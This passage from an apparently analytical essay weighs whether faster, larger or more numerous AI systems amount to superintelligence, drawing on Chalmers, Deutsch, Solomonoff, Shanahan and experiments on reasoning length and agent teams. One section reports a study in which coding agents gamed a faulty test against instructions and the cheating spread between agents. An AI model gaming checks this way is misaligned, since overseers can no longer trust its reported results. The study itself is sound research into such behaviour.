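In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, Hall distinguishes a person's IQ from the knowledge of the scientific community. IQ hardly changes over an adult's life, but scientific knowledge keeps growing and gives scientists better tools for finding more. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity can only make simpler machines, while those above it can make more complex ones. Hall expects that, if people are already above that level, a self-improving AI would resemble the scientific community "but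 run faster". Progress would follow the same curve as before, but each advance would come earlier.

He imagines a brain made of 100,000 able human minds, each running a hundred times as fast as a person. He would call it a "hyperhuman intellect", but thinks it couldn't understand anything those people couldn't have understood given enough centuries. He argues that anyone who disagrees has to believe people could write a program that no arrangement of people could simulate, however fast they ran.

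This last step is mistaken because simulating a process doesn't require understanding it. A large staff of clerks could work through a language model's arithmetic with pencil and paper and eventually write out a correct proof without any of them needing to understand it. The phrase "enough centuries" is also a large concession, because a machine that did centuries of science in a year would fit most people's idea of a singularity.

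Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch* that brains can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that people could remove those limits with the same technology that made the machines fast. He also thinks that enough extra hardware would let people understand any concept. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that some concepts may be beyond us even then, just as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that any specialised hardware for such a concept would itself be a computer, so an artificial device could do its job.

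Patel objected that this seems to imply that anyone could work out quantum computing, although over a fifth of American adults in one survey couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answered that, short of brain damage, the obstacle is software, meaning knowledge, culture and interests that a person could in principle change. This answer is strained because it has to attribute all stable differences between people to what they have learned or want to learn. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of his views, objects more generally that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. People have finite memories and can't wipe and reload their brains, so a quantitative limit can amount to a qualitative one.

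For example, a person with a notebook could follow each step of an argument too long to hold in mind, but might never see why the whole argument works. Someone with a larger memory might see it at once. Deutsch would say this is only a difference in memory, and he may be right, but under Chalmers's definition of AI+ it would count as a difference in intelligence, because the definition excludes only differences in speed.

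If Hall and Deutsch are right, AI+ is still possible, and developers could reach it by giving machines larger memories and better ideas, without a new kind of mind. Their view is a stronger objection to Chalmers's comparison with a mouse, because a superintelligence would know far more than people and work far faster, but people could in principle follow it in a way that mice can't follow us.

### Longer thinking and faster thinking

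Thinking faster means taking the same steps in less time and reaching the same answer, while thinking for longer means taking more steps, which may lead to a different answer. Anthropic's model needed 14 million tokens to find the core of its algorithm for 3-SAT. Writing them in one sequence would take a little over three days at 50 tokens a second and about two hours at 2,000, but the algorithm would be the same. With the faster system, Anthropic could also have used the full three days to produce 560 million tokens. How useful that would be depends on whether a model makes more progress by thinking for longer.

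In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether a language model does better when it is made to reason for longer. They trained a model on 1,000 worked problems, and whenever it was about to stop reasoning, their program added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 per cent, which is only two more problems out of 30. The gain levelled off after about six extensions, and further ones could send the model into repetitive loops.

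Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy, as Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found on several tasks in 2025. One question says that a person has an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant probability about their varieties, and asks how many fruits the person has. The answer is two, but some models got it wrong more often when they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the probability. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to facts that hardly mattered. The researchers chose tasks to bring out such failures, so the results don't show how common the failures are.

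Researchers at Apple reported a different kind of limit the same year, using puzzles they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another and needs at least 2^n − 1 moves for n discs. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size the models failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to reason less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Critics pointed out that a full list of moves for the largest puzzles would not have fitted within the models' output limits, so the test caused part of the failure.

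More recent agents have made better use of long runs. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. But performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each gain of the same size takes ten times as many tokens. An agent that ran ten times as fast could get only one such gain in the same time.

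Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) found that when a model happened to reason for longer than usual about a question, its errors varied more from one attempt to the next. But when they deliberately gave it a larger reasoning budget, its answers became slightly more consistent. An unusually long chain of thought may therefore often be a sign that the model is having trouble with the question rather than the cause of its errors.

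The experiments of 2025 and 2026 used different models and tasks, so they don't measure a trend. They are consistent with Hutter's account, in which some algorithms turn extra computation into better decisions and others level off. On a chip a thousand times as fast, the model that stopped benefiting after six extensions would reply sooner but gain almost nothing else. A model that can still make progress after millions of tokens would gain a great deal. Developers can therefore make speed more valuable by improving the method, so it is risky to judge what fast machines could do from how soon today's models level off.

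### Bottlenecks outside the system

A fast mind still has to wait for slower parts of the world. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a problem as well as a brain. He wrote that improving the brain alone can't raise intelligence without limit, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt can't raise its output without limit, because the other machines soon fall behind.

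A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes this many times as fast:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a gap of this kind in software development in 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. If we treat these as speedups of 2.8-fold in coding and 1.3-fold overall, the formula implies that coding made up about 36 per cent of the work. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent, because people would still have to decide what to build, then review and test it. This is a rough calculation, since coding activity isn't the same as coding speed, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.

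Chollet's analogy is fair for a factory that never changes, but an owner with a much faster conveyor belt has a good reason to replace the other machines. American factories gained little at first from electric motors, which they used to drive machinery laid out for steam engines. They gained much more when they rearranged their buildings around the motors, about forty years after the first power stations opened. Software companies may likewise give AI more of the reviewing and testing. A forty-year delay would be hard to fit within the "decades" that Chalmers allows, but software is easier to rearrange than a factory.

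A speed superintelligence could avoid some of the waiting by working in simulations, but only where people already know enough to simulate the world accurately. Mathematics needs little besides thought and a way of checking proofs. At the other extreme, a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however fast its designers think. AI research lies between the two, because a faster researcher still needs compute to test its ideas.

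## Adding parts or copies, and how that compares with speed

A company can also use extra chips to build a larger AI system or run more copies of its current one, rather than to increase speed. In a larger system, all the parts contribute to one train of thought and exchange internal signals directly. Copies are complete systems that think separately and send each other messages, much as people do.

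Enlarging a language model usually means training a new one with more parameters, and scaling laws predict how far its errors will fall. Copying a model requires no training, because its weights are numbers that can be duplicated. Solomonoff predicted in 1985 that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train but the second would cost very little, because its owners could copy the first machine's memory into it.

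Solomonoff nonetheless thought enlargement was better. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that two experts sharing one head would outdo two sharing only a room. Two scientists working separately do about twice as much as one. They do more if they communicate well, but speech carries little information and doesn't give either of them access to the other's unspoken concepts. The parts of a large machine could share everything in full detail, so he expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive.

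Copies of a language model usually communicate in text, so they have the same difficulty as his two scientists. His claim about large machines is harder to support. Under the scaling laws, each tenfold increase in size reduces error by less than the one before, and nobody knows how reducing error affects scientific productivity.

### The population explosion

Chalmers uses the phrase "population explosion" for a rapid increase in the number of artificial AI researchers, and credits the idea to Solomonoff. Solomonoff attributed progress in computer science to at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. Once people had one machine of human ability, he expected them to need little more than ten years to build ten thousand duplicates, which would roughly match that whole community. He applied his growth equations to the period after that. To convey the effect of a community a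 hundred times as large, he asked readers to imagine the main inventions and discoveries of the past century, including relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, space travel, lasers and computers, all arriving in a single year.

The comparison assumes that a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. Hutter, who is more cautious, imagines a virtual world whose owners use all their extra computing power to add inhabitants. Each inhabitant then has only as much computation as before, so its intelligence stays bounded even if the algorithms improve. The society would still produce more inventions per year, and its intelligence might explode if we regard it as a single organism.

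Hutter doubts that this has to happen. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than ants, but it isn't obvious that a colony keeps getting more intelligent as it grows without limit. He also sees no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

Human history is a better precedent than ants. Robin Hanson observed that the intelligence of human communities has risen over the last 100,000 years by roughly the gap between a mouse and a person, though there is little evidence that brains have changed much. But people also accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions, so the rise doesn't show what larger numbers alone can achieve. Chalmers objected that Hanson gave no reason to expect a similar rise within centuries. A population explosion of artificial researchers might be such a reason, if they add to each other's work.

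### Many attempts and a reliable checker

Numbers help most when only one attempt has to succeed and people can recognise the success. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of N succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and more than 99 per cent after 500. In mathematics, a proof checker lets a company run a model many times and keep only a proof that passes. If a problem is entirely beyond the model, the chance per attempt is zero and no number of attempts will help.

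Without a checker, a group can vote. Suppose 101 voters choose between two answers, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 98 per cent of the time. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time, so adding voters makes the group worse. This result, called the Condorcet jury theorem, is over two centuries old.

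A group can average its members' numerical estimates. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the middle guess of a crowd at a country fair was within 0.8 per cent of the true weight of an ox. Individual guesses varied widely, but some were too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancelled out.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

All three calculations assume independence, but copies of one model aren't independent, because they have the same weights. A model picks each word partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently, but both draw from the same set of likely answers. If the most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes the group more likely to choose it. A model that always gets the same 60 out of 100 questions right will score 60 whether one copy votes or 101 do.

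Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 fairly small open models in teams of up to 30 copies. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3 per cent of the time. If every copy had an independent 34.3 per cent chance on every problem, at least one of 30 would almost always be right. But at least one was right on only 54.4 per cent of the problems, because the copies tended to fail on the same ones. Voting was barely more accurate than using a single copy. Most of the models had to answer before writing out any reasoning, so the scores are low by current standards, but copies of stronger models also add less when they fail on the same problems.

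Averaging helped little with questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. A single copy came within a factor of ten of the true value in 31.6 per cent of cases, compared with 33.4 per cent for the average of 30 copies. At least one of the 30 was that close on 57.3 per cent of the questions, but averaging can't pick out the good estimate. About 87 per cent of the squared error came from biases shared by all copies of a model.

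A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss. If the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, then N members are worth as much, for averaging, as this many independent ones:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at 0.1, a hundred copies count as about nine, and no number of copies counts as more than ten. With ρ at 0.9, the same hundred copies count as about 1.1. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a more flexible law, which developers can fit to a small trial to find out whether more agents would still add independent evidence. The Ringelmann effect is an old finding that each person contributes less as their group grows. Fortuna and Bertalanič report that they fitted the law across 44 conditions and that only teams that mixed different models avoided a hard ceiling.

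However, a mix of models doesn't always outperform the best single model. In tests, a team of five different models made better numerical estimates than any of its members, but on problems with a definite answer, mixed teams did no better than their strongest member.

### Experiments on teams of agents

Besides voting, team members can divide a task between them, criticise each other's work and build on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The members worked separately, talked to each other, answered to a coordinator, or answered to a coordinator and also talked to each other. The researchers tested these arrangements with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which gave 260 combinations. Teams had up to four agents and the same total number of steps as the single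 agent.

The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent, because its members could study regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. On a planning task based on the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe was quick to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Across all tasks and kinds of team, teams scored on average 0.3 per cent lower than a single agent.

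Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended not to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explained little more than a third of the variation in new results. The comparison also put teams at a disadvantage, because the total number of steps was fixed and each member therefore got fewer. A population explosion would add members without taking computation away from the others.

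Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 product in which a lead agent plans a search and sends other agents to carry out parts of it. The system did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on the company's internal test. When asked to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index, it split up the list and found them, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

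The team used far more computation, though. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent used four times as many. On a related public test, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may have come from doing more work rather than organising it better. Early versions also wasted effort. When Anthropic's lead agent gave vague instructions about a shortage of computer chips, one agent investigated the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on current supply chains. Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for such teams at the time, because the parts of a program depend on each other.

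### Small teams, large teams and separate agents

By November 2026 researchers were testing much larger groups. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 hours to work on problems that a program could score, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check. All the agents ran the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers could run 100 agents separately and keep the best result, put them all in one team, or form ten teams of ten and keep the best team's result. Team members shared notes on a forum and had no manager.

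Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the proof task, the best of the separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 54.8 for the best team. The researchers tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and the ten small teams beat it on all four, by 8 to 30 per cent. Going from 64 members to 100 lowered the large team's score every time.

Their explanation combines the effects of communication and repeated attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is about 2.5, so the other ninety attempts add only about one standard deviation. On a task of classifying points in a network, separate agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of a hundred should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation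 of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. A single huge team gets only one attempt, and its members may all settle on the same mediocre approach.

Other work finds that teams can be too large. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises and then falls as more copies of one model join a team, and that tasks in logic and abstract algebra suffer most. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents that built web applications each used the fewest tokens when they worked in teams of about eight. (The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later.) That result concerns token use, not quality, and neither finding rules out better ways of organising agents. Wang and colleagues got better results from a hundred agents by dividing them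 into groups that didn't communicate.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A shared forum can spread bad ideas as well as good ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to find out whether cheating spreads this way. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed it.

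Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that kept a record of each member's submissions, 94 per cent of agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had passed went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, about a third of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated.

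Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. The share of cheaters among the others rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the share down to 12 per cent.

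Cheating was unusually tempting because it was the only way to pass these problems. The effect also wasn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a successful cheat, and when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. Even so, the results matter for any plan that relies on large numbers of agents and an automatic checker. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way to fool the checker, the earlier formula gives a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred attempts will find one. If the agent that finds the trick shares it, others are more likely to use it.

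### A hundred copies or a hundredfold speed

Suppose a research project takes one system 100 days. The system spends 20 days on serial thought, in which each step depends on the one before. It spends 70 days on thought that copies of the system could divide, such as checking many separate cases, and the other 10 waiting for an experiment.

A hundred copies still need 20 days for the serial part and 10 for the experiment, but they finish the divisible part in 0.7 days, for a total of 30.7 days. One system that thinks a hundred times faster finishes all 90 days of thought in 0.9 days and still needs 10 for the experiment, for a total of 10.9 days.

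| Increase | With more copies | With one faster system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 65 days | 55 days |
| 10 times | 37 days | 19 days |
| 100 times | 30.7 days | 10.9 days |
| No limit | 30 days | 10 days |

Speed saves more time than copies at every level because it shortens both serial and divisible thought. The size of the advantage depends on how much of the work is serial. If all 90 days of thought were divisible, a hundred copies would also take 10.9 days. The calculation favors the copies, since it assumes that they divide the work perfectly and lose no time communicating. It also treats the ten days of waiting as fixed. If those days were made up of ten short, independent experiments, either a faster system or a group of copies could plan them all at once and run them side by side, provided there was enough equipment.

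### Whether a fast system can replace a group

The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast system should do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do, because it can take each member's turn itself. A group also needs a task it can divide, loses more to communication, and can't finish any single part as quickly as the fast system could. In the guide's example, a person who runs at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people who all search for it finish only a little sooner than one.

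AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, makes a similar point about corporations. A corporation's employees can divide up the design of a phone or run thousands of coffee shops at the same time, but no number of them could write an operating system in a minute.

One reply is that groups contain people with different knowledge and different ways of thinking. The guide answers that a single fast system could try different approaches at different times. It could, but it may not unless someone makes it. On the network task, Wang and colleagues found that giving one agent 12 hours instead of six raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that worked together for six hours, which is the same total agent time, gained 5.4 points over a single agent. A system twice as fast would have fitted the 12-hour run into six hours and still scored lower than the pair.

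The result doesn't refute the argument, because the owner of the fast system could use it to run both agents in turn. That would reproduce the pair's work exactly, though it would need some extra memory and time for switching. The argument is therefore right about fast machines, but a single mind that follows one line of thought may get stuck on it, however fast it runs. Copies also gain less from diversity than people do, because people start with different knowledge, while copies of a model differ only in the paths they happen to take.

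### The price of speed

Making a system a hundred times faster usually costs much more than running a hundred copies of it. Solomonoff thought in 1985 that large parallel computers were the cheapest way to match the processing capacity of a brain, and the way chips run language models supports him. A chip that can read all of a model's weights 48 times a second limits a single copy to about 48 tokens a second, but all the copies on the chip can share each reading. A hundred copies could produce about 4,800 tokens a second in total if the chip had enough memory to store each copy's context and could do the arithmetic fast enough.

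In practice the chip would run out of memory first, so the company would need several chips. To make *one* copy produce 4,800 tokens a second, it would have to spread the weights over at least a hundred chips. Ordinary processors have a similar problem. Raising the clock speed usually requires a higher voltage, so as a rule of thumb, doubling the speed takes about eight times the power, while adding a second processor only doubles the power.

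The table above therefore compares options with very different prices. However, in the 100-day project, a system only 4.3 times as fast as the original finishes as soon as a hundred copies do. A company with a lot of serial work might reasonably pay for a modest increase in speed first, then spend the rest of its budget on copies.

### What parallel researchers lose to duplication

Groups of researchers also lose time by doing the same work twice. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* cited James Watson and Francis Crick, who raced other teams to find the structure of DNA. Anyone with the right tools would probably have found it within months, so the extra teams brought the discovery forward only slightly.

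Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. In a common model, N researchers working at the same time produce N^λ times as much as one. If λ (lambda) is 1, output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. In a 2020 study of whether ideas are getting harder to find, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used 0.75 as an alternative to 1. At 0.75, a hundred researchers do the work of about 32. Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves combined the results of many studies in the same year and put the average at about 0.2. At that value, a hundred researchers do the work of two or three.

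The difference in λ is large enough to change how copies compare with speed. If this scaling applied to the divisible part of the 100-day project, a hundred copies would need about 32 days in total with λ at 0.75, and 58 with λ at 0.2. A single system not quite twice as fast as the original would also finish in 58 days.

These figures come from human research, and it isn't clear how well they apply to AI copies. When a country hires more researchers, the new ones may be less able than the existing ones, whereas every copy is as good as the first. Rival companies also hide their results from each other, which copies with one owner have no reason to do. But copies that think alike are more likely to have the same idea at the same time. Kim and colleagues put the overlap between their agents' work at 0.41 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. They define this measure in one place as the share of subtasks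 that several agents did and in another as the similarity of what the agents wrote, so it only loosely indicates duplication.

Duplication is also hard to separate from other reasons why large fields progress slowly. In the same discussion, one participant used four lists of significant advances to calculate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. This participant blamed a shortage of attention, since scientists can read only so many papers and most new results go unnoticed. Another participant, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, thought that the easy discoveries had run out. The first experiments needed little more than a sheet of graphene and a few wires, but within years a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless layers and placing wires on them very precisely. Copies could solve the attention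 problem if they read everything the others wrote, but they would still face the harder experiments.

### Whether numbers can replace talent

According to AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists probably couldn't have invented general relativity together, because Einstein was thinking at a higher level. The claim is plausible but hard to test on people. Wang and colleagues ran a roughly similar test with AI. For the price of five runs of GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, they could run several teams of the smaller Qwen model. The teams did better on four of the eight tasks compared. On the proof task, one run of the stronger model beat one team, but eight teams reached 52.0, while five runs of the stronger model reached 47.9 for the same price.

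Many attempts can therefore make up for some difference in ability, at least where a program can score each one. The physicists would have had no such program, so one of them would have needed to have the right idea and the others to recognise it. Recognising a new theory of gravity may take much of the talent needed to invent it. A commenter on the AISafety.info article suggested that ordinary minds, if organised cleverly enough, could act as a greater mind. That is possible in principle, since people could carry out the steps of any program by hand. But the intelligence would then come from whoever designed the organisation, and a group of average minds might never think of the design.

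### The instant Manhattan Project and Shanahan's requirement

Chalmers combined speed and numbers in his reply to Drew McDermott, who doubted that superintelligence is possible. He argued that even if human thought is already close to the best possible algorithm, speed and population explosions alone might produce something "very close to AI++". He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, if not mice. The gap would be even wider if hundreds of AI+ systems replaced the geniuses.

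Five years is about 158 million seconds, so even with hundreds of members, the being would have to think 158 million times as fast as the project's scientists to finish the work in one second. At a million times human speed, it would take a little over two and a half minutes, which hardly weakens the point. The larger difficulty is that the project spent much of its time building plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and the being would have to wait for those plants however quickly it designed the bomb.

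The example also fits awkwardly with Chalmers's assumption that speed alone isn't intelligence. He accepts that the boundary is hard to draw, and suggests that we separate improvements in speed from improvements in the algorithm as well as we can, then stipulate which count as gains in "intelligence".

In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) prefers a stricter definition of AI+, which requires it to be more than people could get by speeding up human-level AI, enlarging it or running more copies of it. He imagines a society of human-level AIs that live at enormous speed in a virtual utopia, with no need to compete for food or energy. They might make a great deal of progress, as people have since the Stone Age without any obvious change to their brains. Shanahan asks what would lie beyond the limit of that progress, if there is one.

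Shanahan proposes one such limit. People can distinguish how things seem from how they are, which allows them to do science but also to wonder whether everything they perceive is an illusion. This leads them to questions about mind and matter that they can neither answer nor give up. He blames an ingrained habit of dividing the world into subject and object. Larger or faster brains, or more of them in a better organisation, would still have this habit, but an AI without our biological heritage might not.

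Chalmers points out that Shanahan's superintelligent beings hold the philosophical views Shanahan finds most attractive. By the same reasoning, he jokes, AI++ systems will certainly be dualists, who believe, as Chalmers does, that consciousness is something beyond the physical. Using Shanahan's definition in the argument for a singularity raises another problem, because an AI that no longer worried about the mind–body problem might be no better than we are at designing machines.

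The definitions also differ on size. Chalmers can count a larger language model as more intelligent when it solves problems that a smaller one couldn't. On Shanahan's definition, developers could keep enlarging a human-level model and greatly improve its results without ever producing AI+.

Chalmers's assumption excludes only speed, so it is unclear whether running more systems could produce AI+. If we judge by outputs, a team of human-level systems that together outperformed every person could count as a single AI+. It would then be odd not to count one fast machine that did each member's work in turn and produced the same outputs. Counting both would make the extension premise much easier to satisfy, since the owners of a human-level AI could start copying it at once. If neither counts, the owners need a larger system or a better algorithm.
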